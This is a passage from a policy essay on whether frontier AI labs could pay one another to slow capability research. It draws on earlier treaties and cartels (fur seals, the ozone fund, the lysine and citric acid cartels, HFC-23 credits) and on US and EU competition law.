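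A second version of the theorem rules out such extortion. It assumes instead that effort has diminishing returns and that the temptation to shirk rises ever faster with effort. If the insiders treated outsiders differently after different histories, they would be asking for different levels of effort. An average of the two levels would give the insiders a larger total, so they couldn't have chosen the best plan in both cases.

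Suppose a pact promises to pay a start-up outside it 10 for holding back for three years, and each year there is a 50 percent chance that the members renegotiate before paying. The promise has a one in eight chance of surviving, so it is worth at most 1.25 to the start-up. If the chance of renegotiation is 10 percent a year, the promise is worth up to 7.3. Regular meetings to update standards, like those in the Accord, are sensible in a fast-moving field, but they make long-term promises to non-members harder to believe.

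A coalition can still pay outsiders at the end of each period for what they did during it. An insider that refuses to pay its share can expect the other insiders to punish it, and that threat remains credible even if the insiders can renegotiate. In Miller and Watson's climate example, such payments lead an outsider to cut pollution more than an otherwise identical insider does, although the insider ends up better off.

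A promise of profits ten years from now would therefore give a non-member of a safety pact little reason to hold back today. The charities that would benefit from a windfall pledge are in an even weaker position than the outsiders in the model, because they have no AI development on hold that they could resume if the signatories change the terms.

The best reply to the theorem is to make the recipient a member of the coalition. The other members can't take away a member's reward without its agreement, so what it gets after a renegotiation can depend on how it behaved before. The theorem therefore does not rule out profit sharing among a pact's own members. It also assumes that nobody outside the coalition enforces the coalition's promises. If the shares are already in a trust and the recipient can veto changes to the trust's terms, the members can't cancel the payment.

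This reply is convincing for payments among members while the race continues, but much weaker for the winner's payment at the end. Members discipline one another by threatening to withhold future cooperation, and a decisive winner no longer needs that cooperation. Membership therefore stops protecting a lab's claim on the winner's profits just when the claim falls due.

### Which payments are easiest to believe

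| Payment, from most to least credible | What stops the payer from keeping it | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow, released monthly | A custodian already has it | The custodian or evaluator is biased |
| Shares in a trust, released in stages | The payer would have to breach the contract openly | A winner powerful enough to ignore the courts dilutes the shares or moves the business |
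| Monthly cash or computing power without escrow | The payer wants next month's restraint | The race is within a few months of its end |
| A share of profits that the winner promises to other members | The winner needs its rivals' cooperation or fears a court | One lab wins decisively |
| A future reward for non-members | The members' goodwill | The members renegotiate |

The table leaves out cash paid at signing because the payer can't go back on it. The receiver, however, can keep the cash and still race. Shares rank below escrowed money because their value still depends on how the winner runs the company. Computing power ranks with monthly cash because the payer can stop supplying either, although the receiver may find lost computing power harder to replace.

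Cash in escrow is the most credible payment, but it is also the one that labs can least afford in large amounts, because most of a frontier lab's value lies in profits it hasn't yet earned. A promise to share those profits could cover a far larger sum, but it depends on the winner's willingness to pay. Shares in a trust are the best compromise for a large payment, because they let a lab hand over part of its future profits before it knows whether it will win.

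## What payments did in earlier treaties and cartels

Governments and companies have paid rivals to hold back before. A treaty on seal hunting gave former hunters a share of the harvest, much as a prize-sharing rule would. A fund helped poorer countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two cartels made members that sold too much pay those that sold too little. The most instructive failure was a scheme that paid chemical plants to destroy a waste gas, which led the plants to make more of it.

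### Sealskins for leaving the seals alone

By 1911 hunters had brought the fur seals of the North Pacific close to collapse. The seals bred on a few islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan. *The Protection of Fur Seals in the North Pacific Ocean* (1945) explains that hunters on land could pick out young males without harming the herd, because each breeding male mates with many females. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted in open water, where crews killed females too. An arbitration tribunal set rules for hunting at sea in 1893, but the rules failed and the hunting increased, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*.

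The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 banned hunting seals at sea and paid the countries that gave it up. The United States and Russia each promised 15 percent of the skins from their islands to Canada, for which Britain signed, and 15 percent to Japan. Japan, which had the smallest herd, promised 10 percent of its harvest to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, as an advance on future skins.

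The advance compensated them for the business they were giving up, but once paid, it gave them no reason to stay in the treaty. The yearly share of skins did, and it became more valuable as the herd recovered. Japan would get 3,000 skins from a harvest of 20,000 and 9,000 from a harvest of 60,000.

The negotiators also saw that a herd's owner could avoid sharing skins by stopping the harvest. The United States therefore guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 skins each a year, or $10,000 each if it stopped the killing, unless the herd fell below 100,000. Russia and Japan had to harvest at least 5 percent of their herds annually in the last ten years of the fifteen-year treaty, if the herds were large enough. The American guarantee soon mattered, because in 1912 Congress stopped commercial killing for five years. A contract to share AI profits would need a similar minimum, since a winning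 developer that reinvested everything could report no profit for years.

Any member's navy could seize a ship caught hunting seals at sea, but only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members also closed their ports to the hunters and refused all North Pacific sealskins without an official mark, including those from countries that had never signed. A hunter from one of those countries would therefore have lost access to the London market, which set the price the treaty used to value skins.

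The American herd grew from a few hundred thousand seals at most to well over a million. Japan's share was enough to keep it in the treaty for almost thirty years, but Japan complained that the seals were eating too many of its fish. The treaty ended when Japan withdrew on 23 October 1940, the date given in UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1911).

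Barrett (2003), in *The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty and the theory of international cooperation*, links this case to the theory of stable agreements. In that theory's terms, the skins raised the payoff from staying in the treaty, and the import ban lowered the payoff from leaving. It is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone, but the ban let the owners pay less. Without it, they would have had to match what a hunter could earn by selling freely in London.

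### Money and trade threats in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries as well. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out.

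In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The trade restrictions were already in the treaty when China and India refused to sign, so the threat alone had not persuaded them. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. Mexico, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria had all joined in 1988, before the Fund existed. Countries that depended on imported chemicals had more to fear from a trade ban, although the ten-year delay also made joining easier. The threat was probably the main reason the smaller countries joined, and the money was probably the main reason China and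 India did. The timing can't confirm this, because the trade restrictions began to take effect in the same year that members agreed on the Fund.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid its largest sums in instalments. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories over about a decade, and each year's payment depended on independent checks. China ended nearly all production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The new emissions came from illegal production outside the funded factories that inspectors had been checking.

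The Fund covered factories' costs but was not meant to let them profit from having polluted. That principle is harder to apply to an AI lab. Engineers can estimate the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory, but most of what a lab gives up by slowing down is profit it might have made, and the lab knows more about that than anyone else. Paying "agreed costs" would therefore work much better for evaluators, security and safety testing than for delay.

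### Cartels that made members buy from each other

In the early 1990s, the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, ran an illegal cartel that fixed prices and gave each member a sales quota. The five main producers of citric acid, which is used in food, drinks and detergents, did the same. Members of the lysine cartel reported their monthly sales to the Japanese company Ajinomoto, which compiled a scorecard. *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged* (Hammond, 2001), a speech by an American prosecutor, explains that a company that had exceeded its quota at the end of the year had to buy an amount equal to the excess from companies that had sold less than theirs.

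Suppose lysine sells for 100 a ton and costs 60 to make. A company that sells one ton too many earns an extra 40. If it must then buy a ton from a rival for 100, it can resell that ton and make one fewer itself, which saves 60. The purchase therefore costs it a net 40, which cancels the gain, and the rival earns the 40 instead.

When a cartel bases payments on reported sales, a company can owe less by reporting less. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) models why members might tell the truth anyway. Each of *n* firms pays an amount *z* for every unit it reports selling, and the other firms split the money equally. With three firms and a *z* of 10, a firm that takes a customer from a rival pays 10 and loses the 5 it would have received from the rival's sale. This costs the firm 15 per unit, which removes the reason to undercut rivals.

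To keep the reports honest, the cartel must be more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Leaving aside the discount for time, a firm reports its last unit if

added chance of collapse × value of the cartel to the firm ≥ *z*.

If the cartel is worth 500 to a firm and hiding a unit saves it 10, the firm's choice depends on how much the missing unit raises the chance of collapse. If the chance rises by 3 percentage points, hiding the unit costs the firm 15 on average, so it reports the unit. If the chance rises by only 1 point, the average cost is 5, so the firm hides it.

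This works because customers buy a fairly predictable total, so a hidden sale makes the reported total look too low. If demand is so erratic that low totals are common, the cartel collapses too often to be worth protecting. In a simple version with *n* firms, where all levels of demand between a minimum and a maximum are equally likely, the maximum must be less than *n*/(*n* − 2) times the minimum. That limit is 3 times the minimum with three firms, but only 1.67 times with five. Even an honest cartel will sometimes break up, since its members can't be sure whether a low total means weak demand or a lie.

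The record fits the model fairly well. The lysine producer Cheil admitted giving the other members misleading figures, and Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecard, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. But the reported 1994 sales were close to the quotas. Investigators later compared the reports in a carbonless paper cartel with real sales and found the reports accurate.

In the citric acid cartel, a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from the others the following year. At a November 1991 meeting, members decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), and Harrington and Skrzypacz say it seems to have done so. They also write that independent Swiss auditors checked the sales reports, but according to the European Commission's decision on citric acid, nobody audited the figures independently. Members could instead compare them with the totals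 published by their trade association. In both accounts, members could check the reports against a figure from outside the cartel.

Citric acid prices in Europe rose by 40 percent in 14 months. From mid-1993, imports from China increased sharply, and the cartel found it harder to hold the price. Members accused each other of cheating, and the cartel ended in May 1995. The payments had dealt with cheating by members, but they couldn't restrain producers that had never joined.

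### Credits that made waste valuable

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. One tonne warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, plants in developing countries could destroy the gas and earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent destroyed. Companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own climate targets.

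If a plant produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant, destroying that HFC-23 earns 351 credits, worth €3,510 at an assumed price of €10 each. The German research institute Öko-Institut (2005) warned early on that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make, and that companies might build new plants just to collect them.

By May 2011 the 19 registered projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all those issued under the scheme, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011). *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated*, by another campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), put spending on such credits since 2005 at several billion euros. EIA (2010) argued that it would be far cheaper to pay plants in developing countries what it cost them to burn the gas.

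The best evidence of what the plants did comes from their own monitoring data. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. This evidence is stronger than a comparison between different plants because the equipment was the same with and without credits.

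Joint Implementation, a related scheme for industrialised countries, had a similar result in Russia. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied Russian plants that earned credits for destroying these two potent greenhouse gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the plants' output of these waste gases rose sharply after crediting began in 2008.

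Payments for destroying waste sometimes work. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent additional emissions cuts. But one of the six largest project types they examined, destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, did well overall. Nitrous oxide is a far weaker greenhouse gas than HFC-23, so a plant had less to gain by making more of it. Kollmuss and colleagues also concluded that oversight by the host country alone is not enough.

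In November 2011 the UN board that ran the Clean Development Mechanism cut the credits allowed for HFC-23 by two thirds, as EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) records. EIA argued that this still left plants with a reason to overproduce. In the example above, a plant would still earn 117 credits, worth €1,170, for every tonne of refrigerant.

After the European Union moved to end the payments by banning the credits from its carbon market, China threatened to release its stock of the gas, according to Climate Control News' *China threatens to vent*. The plants had no duty to destroy the gas, so the payments had given them something to bargain with.

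### Which conditions AI developers could meet

| Case | What the parties could measure | Number of parties | Outsiders | Penalty besides losing the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Skins taken on land, each with an official mark | 4 | Members refused their skins | Seizure of ships |
| Ozone treaty | Each country's production and trade in CFCs | Many, but few large holdouts | Members restricted trade with them | The same trade restrictions |
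| Lysine | Reported sales, checked against fairly steady demand | 5 | No important newcomer after 1991 | Threats of a price war |
| Citric acid | Reported sales, checked against industry totals | 5 | Chinese exporters undercut the cartel | Distrust and a possible return to low prices |
| HFC-23 credits | Gas destroyed, but not what plants would otherwise have made | 19 projects | Rules restricted new plants | None |

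The HFC-23 scheme measured the destroyed gas well enough, but it paid for reductions from a baseline nobody could observe. An AI pact would have the same flaw if it paid labs for research they said they had given up. It should instead pay labs for keeping the computing power they use for research below a stated limit, which an auditor can check without guessing what the lab would have done otherwise.

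That amount is still harder to verify than lysine sales, because a hidden training run leaves no customer unaccounted for. The pact could create a similar discrepancy by requiring labs to account for all their chips. A lab that hid research would then have to claim that the chips had served customers or stood idle, and an auditor could check that claim against the lab's revenue and electricity use.

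The United States has few enough frontier labs for such a scheme, but their business is much less predictable than the lysine trade. Harrington and Skrzypacz's range of 1.67 for five firms covers only unexpected swings, so steady growth would not be a problem. Anthropic, however, badly underestimated its own growth. It is only one company, but its error suggests that labs could not rely on expected totals to expose false reports. They would need inspections or the reporting chips described earlier.

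Of the conditions for a lasting agreement, AI is furthest from meeting the one on outsiders. Chinese labs could undercut a pact of American developers, as Chinese exporters undercut the citric acid cartel. The cost of chips keeps most start-ups away from the frontier, but it doesn't stop companies that already have large data centres. The seal treaty closed a market to outsiders. Labs can't do that themselves, but governments could restrict the sale of chips to developers that refuse the limits, or the sale of those developers' models.

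Labs could arrange some penalties among themselves, such as forfeited deposits or an end to rented computing power. In the successful treaties, though, governments imposed the penalties, both on countries that took payments and on those that did not. Labs can take a deposit only from a developer that has agreed to pay one.

### Paying for restraint without paying for threats

A pact that pays each member what it could get by leaving gives every member a reason to make leaving more profitable. In the earlier example of labs A, B and C, A could get 42 by leaving and received 45⅓ to stay. Suppose A spends 4 on extra data centres that raise its leaving payoff to 51. The three labs now need 119 of the pact's 120 to stay, and A receives 51⅓. A has spent 4 to gain 6, without ever using the data centres to race. If B and C also raised their leaving payoffs by 9 each, the three would need 137 and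 the pact would fail.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) shows that the lysine producers bargained this way. ADM built a plant that roughly doubled the world's lysine capacity. It invited its rivals to inspect the plant and sold at low prices to show them what refusing a deal would cost. In July 1992 Ajinomoto and another Japanese producer, Kyowa, proposed quotas that reflected each company's market power and investment.

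| Producer | Quota proposed in July 1992, tonnes | Quota for 1994, tonnes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 84,000 | 14% |
| ADM | 48,000 | 67,000, plus a share of growth | at least 40% |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 46,000 | 24% |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 34,000 or 37,000 | 66% or 80% |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 17,000 | 183% |

Harrington and Skrzypacz present the 1992 figures as agreed, but the Commission records that the Korean producers, Sewon and Cheil, rejected them. They held out longest and gained the most proportionally. Cheil stayed away from a meeting and got a larger quota when it returned. Sewon expanded its factory and then demanded 50,000 tonnes for 1995. Ajinomoto offered 40,000 and said it would buy another 6,000 from Sewon to sell under the Ajinomoto brand. Sewon refused because it wanted to sell 46,000 tonnes itself.

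The producers may have built factories for reasons other than winning quotas, since the market was growing and ADM expected to make money from lysine anyway. But capacity improved a company's bargaining position whatever the reason for building it, and the same would be true of data centres.

The starting point for payments matters too, because paying labs to cut their research share below last year's level would make them race hardest in the year before the pact began. Suppose a pact pays a lab 2 for every percentage point it cuts. A lab at 30 percent that plans to cut to 10 would receive 40. If it first spends 25 on raising its share to 50 percent for a year, it would receive 80 and end up 15 better off.

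Payments could also attract new developers. Suppose six labs share 60 a year for holding back, and a start-up must spend 30 to reach the frontier and qualify for an equal share. At 10 percent interest, a permanent income of 10 a year is worth 100, far more than entry costs. Companies would keep joining until there were twenty members receiving 3 a year each, an income worth only the 30 spent to enter. The pact would then have funded fourteen more developers that could race if the money stopped. The HFC-23 evidence is stronger for the first danger than for this one, because it shows existing plants producing more waste, while new plants built for the credits were mainly something people warned about.

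The Clean Development Mechanism tried to prevent that. According to SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*, it limited eligibility to discourage companies from building plants for the credits, though a December 2005 conference let some new plants back in under restrictions. It also limited how much of an existing plant's output could earn credits. These output caps limited the damage, but Schneider's results suggest that plants aimed to reach them.

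An AI pact could avoid some of this by basing eligibility and payments on each lab's position at a past date. The best date would be before the September 2026 endorsements of a slower pace, which gave everyone reason to expect a deal. Computing power bought after that date would not raise a lab's payment. The citric acid cartel similarly based its quotas on average sales in 1988–90, before the cartel formed.

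A fixed date is hard on growing companies. Hoffmann-La Roche complained that its citric acid quota kept it from benefiting from a growing European market, and a lab growing as fast as Anthropic would object even more strongly. The pact could raise the limits on a schedule agreed at the start. It should not renegotiate them when a member has built more, since that would bring back the kind of bargaining seen in the lysine cartel.

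Developers that reached the frontier after the cut-off date would receive nothing for holding back, so the pact would need another way to restrain them. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, from the American environmental group NRDC, suggests allowing the chemical plants to operate only if they destroy the gas. Governments could likewise require every developer that uses large amounts of computing power to obey the common rule, so that a newcomer would have to accept the limit without payment to get its chips.

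## Whether competition law lets rivals pay each other to hold back

Companies can safely obey a limit that a government imposes, but competitors that agree on one among themselves may break antitrust law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without considering any justification, because such agreements almost always hurt customers. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

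A limit on capability research looks like a restriction on output, since it delays products that customers would otherwise buy. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble. The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A lab that pauses by its own choice does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. A contract in which labs promise each other to pause risks being held illegal per se. If each lab instead signs separately with a shared auditor, the labs have a better argument for the rule of reason, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

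Courts have less experience with agreements to limit innovation than with agreements to limit output. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, but the carmakers settled without admitting it, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

If a pact breaks competition law, customers can sue for three times their losses. If it made AI subscriptions worth $5 a month less to 50 million Americans, they would lose $3 billion in a year and could claim $9 billion. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a lab that had held back might be unable to collect what its rivals owed it. Escrow accounts and share trusts would then offer much less protection than they appear to.

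### What a payment adds

The Supreme Court considered payments for delay in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay held a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel it sold. Actavis wanted to sell a generic version and argued that the patent was invalid or didn't cover its product. Solvay sued, and they settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said this money was for the promotion, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it was for the delay.

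Paying a rival to stay out of a market can benefit both companies at their customers' expense. Suppose a drug earns its maker 100 a year without competition, but the maker and a rival would earn only 30 each if the rival entered. If the maker pays the rival 40 a year to stay out, the maker keeps 60, and both earn more than they would by competing.

The Court held, by five votes to three, that a payment of this kind can break antitrust law even if the patent might have kept the rival out anyway. It rejected the FTC's request to presume such payments illegal and told the lower courts to use the rule of reason. A large payment needs a justification, for example that the payer saved about that much in legal costs or received services worth the money. Paying to remove even a small risk of competition does not count as a justification, so a lab could not defend a payment by arguing that the recipient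 would probably never have caught up.

In an earlier example, labs B and C promised lab A 15 for a year of restraint that cost it 12. If A also ran safety tests worth 3 to B and C, the tests would justify 3 of the 15. The remaining 12 would cover the business A gave up, and a court would find that part suspicious. The payments that work best at keeping a member in a pact are the hardest to defend, because they have to reflect what the member could earn by competing.

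Courts might not even apply the rule of reason to a deal between AI labs. Solvay's patent gave it some right to exclude competitors, but no lab has a right to stop its rivals from training models. *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) may therefore be a closer precedent. In that case, two companies that taught courses for the bar exam agreed that one would leave Georgia to the other, which would pay its former competitor $100 per student and 40 percent of any revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course rose from $150 to over $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face.

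Sharing profits has also failed in court. Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, kept separate newsrooms but set prices together and split their combined profits in a fixed ratio. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court objected to the profit pool because it reduced the papers' incentive to compete. Prize sharing among AI labs would be designed to have the same effect. Congress responded to the ruling in 1970 with the Newspaper Preservation Act, which exempts some such arrangements from antitrust law, so lawmakers have been willing to authorise profit pools when they thought the public would benefit.

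### Whether preventing a catastrophe counts as a defence

The obvious justification for a pact would be that it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code stopped engineers from competing on price, which the society argued would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Under the rule of reason, defendants have to show benefits to competition, and a court may refuse to weigh other benefits.

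The labs could try to present safety as a benefit to competition. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. Labs might similarly argue that nobody can sell AI after a catastrophe, or that customers will buy powerful models only if they trust the industry. This is more promising than telling a court that competition is too dangerous, but the comparison is weak because labs already sell AI without a pact.

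Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a model fails a test, because the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on people who are not customers. A permanent speed limit would lack that trigger, and adding payments would make it look even more like a commercial bargain. The labs would also choose the limit's terms. Gan notes that the common rule in the model maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses to everyone else, so even labs acting in good faith could agree on a pace that suited them better than it suited the public.

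Courts have reason to be wary, since companies have used safety to exclude competitors before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how far safety could justify limiting competition. Unnamed experts considered an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine cooperation. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars regulators and courts from weighing safety gains against lost competition, and that accepting safety as a justification would invite many others.

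### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

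The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked messages, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow government waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane's confirmation that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

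No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026, and no formal defence from the companies appears to be public. The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. Altman's statement is the closest thing to a stated position.

On this evidence the claim looks weak, mainly because four executives can favour a slower pace without promising one another anything, and because Hassabis left the details open. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an agreement, since competitors can behave alike without one. American law also largely protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. The weeks of joint work may matter more, but only if they included a commitment on speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that their subscriptions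 lost value.

A pact with payments would give future plaintiffs evidence of the agreement they need to prove. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also establish that competitors agreed to it. A payment schedule would do the same, and would show how much each lab is paid to hold back.

### Cooperation that the law probably allows

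Most safety work between labs does not limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that courts would probably uphold joint testing, incident reports and shared evaluation methods under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead also supports sharing computing power for safety work, partly because it would help smaller labs. This would be a payment in kind, but its purpose is to get the testing done, not to reward a lab for slowing down. Felstead does not discuss cash for restraint, shared profits or stakes in rivals.

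Some other ways of compensating a member would clearly be illegal. Two labs could not agree on a minimum price, even to fund worthy safety research. They also could not agree that one would sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge real research partnerships under the rule of reason and, if the partnerships notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. In the subscription example, that limit would cut the maximum claim from $9 billion to $3 billion. But the Act does not protect agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of products, or that allocate markets. It also excludes exchanges of information about sales and profits unless the research reasonably requires them, and a profit-sharing contract would depend on that information. Felstead suggests amending the Act to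 cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and remain open to review. The amendment would also need to mention payments if labs were to rely on them.

Labs can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't give an answer. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. General guidelines have the same limits. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to address AI safety and security specifically.

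Lawyers disagree about how urgently labs need a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An article in ProMarket warns that even an alliance to share sensitive information and best practices risks breaking section 1. The two views are compatible if the alliance is careful about what it shares, but neither offers much support for paying a competitor to slow down.

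### Exemptions and public funds

A waiver would need a basis in statute to protect payments from private lawsuits. Congress exempted some information sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Felstead describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modeled on that act, that would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce risks from frontier models. Assistance would probably include computing power for a rival's safety tests, but it might not include money for delaying a product, and courts tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

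Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already let the executive branch approve a pact. It allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying them out. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. If an approved agreement on AI included a payment schedule, the payments would probably have the same protection, though that would be a new use of the law.

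The present administration seems unlikely to approve an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that the companies are sincere in asking for both regulation and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable when the companies that would write the limits also lead the market.

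A government-run fund would avoid much of this problem, because officials would set the limit and the payments. In 2003, for example, the US government paid about $46 million to retire 91 boats that caught groundfish off the Pacific coast. Most of the money was a loan, which the remaining fishers repay through a fee on their catch. The fishers who stay in business therefore pay those who leave, as members of a pact might, but a law authorises the payments. Congress could similarly charge each frontier AI developer a levy and pay those that keep within a research limit. If the limit were compulsory, developers would not need to be paid to accept it, and the fund could concentrate on the labs that the limit hurt most.

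A foundation could pay one lab to slow down with less legal risk than a rival could, because the foundation doesn't compete with the lab. But if it paid several labs on condition that all of them slowed down, plaintiffs could argue that the labs were using the foundation to coordinate. The shared auditor in Felstead's third design raises the same concern.

### Joining companies together

Labs could also merge, which would turn payments between competitors into transfers within one company. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under section 1. After a merger, the owner could slow one team and fund the other as it liked.

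The merger itself would face section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. Two of the few frontier labs would struggle to pass that test, especially if they said they were merging to compete less. Section 7 also covers purchases of part of a company. Regulators have let technology companies take large stakes in labs, but labs holding a third of each other, as full prize sharing would require, would invite a challenge.

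A joint venture is more realistic if it does real work, such as running safety tests or building a model for evaluating other models. Labs could own the company jointly, and each could contribute chips and receive results. A venture that only collected money and paid it to members that held back would be a cartel.

### Where European law differs

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, and it expressly mentions limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, with those that stayed in business compensating those that left. It held that the plan's object was to restrict competition. In the *Lundbeck*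 case in 2021, it took the same view of payments to delay generic drugs.

Article 101, by contrast, contains an exception for agreements that contribute to technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Labs could argue that their customers also benefit when the danger of a catastrophe falls. They would still have to show that a slowdown counts as progress and that no milder restriction would work, which is hard when the size of the danger is so uncertain.

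European rules also automatically exempt some joint research, but not agreements to limit output, and competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. Labs cannot count on the Commission's support either, since Europe's top antitrust official holds that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A worldwide pact needs approval in both the United States and Europe, because an American exemption does not bind European authorities.

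### What directors may agree to

Company law is a smaller obstacle. Delaware courts usually defer to boards on donations and would probably do the same for a side payment, which is easier to justify because the company gets something in return. In the earlier example, lab B paid 3⅔ and kept 36⅓, when an all-out race would have left it with 20.

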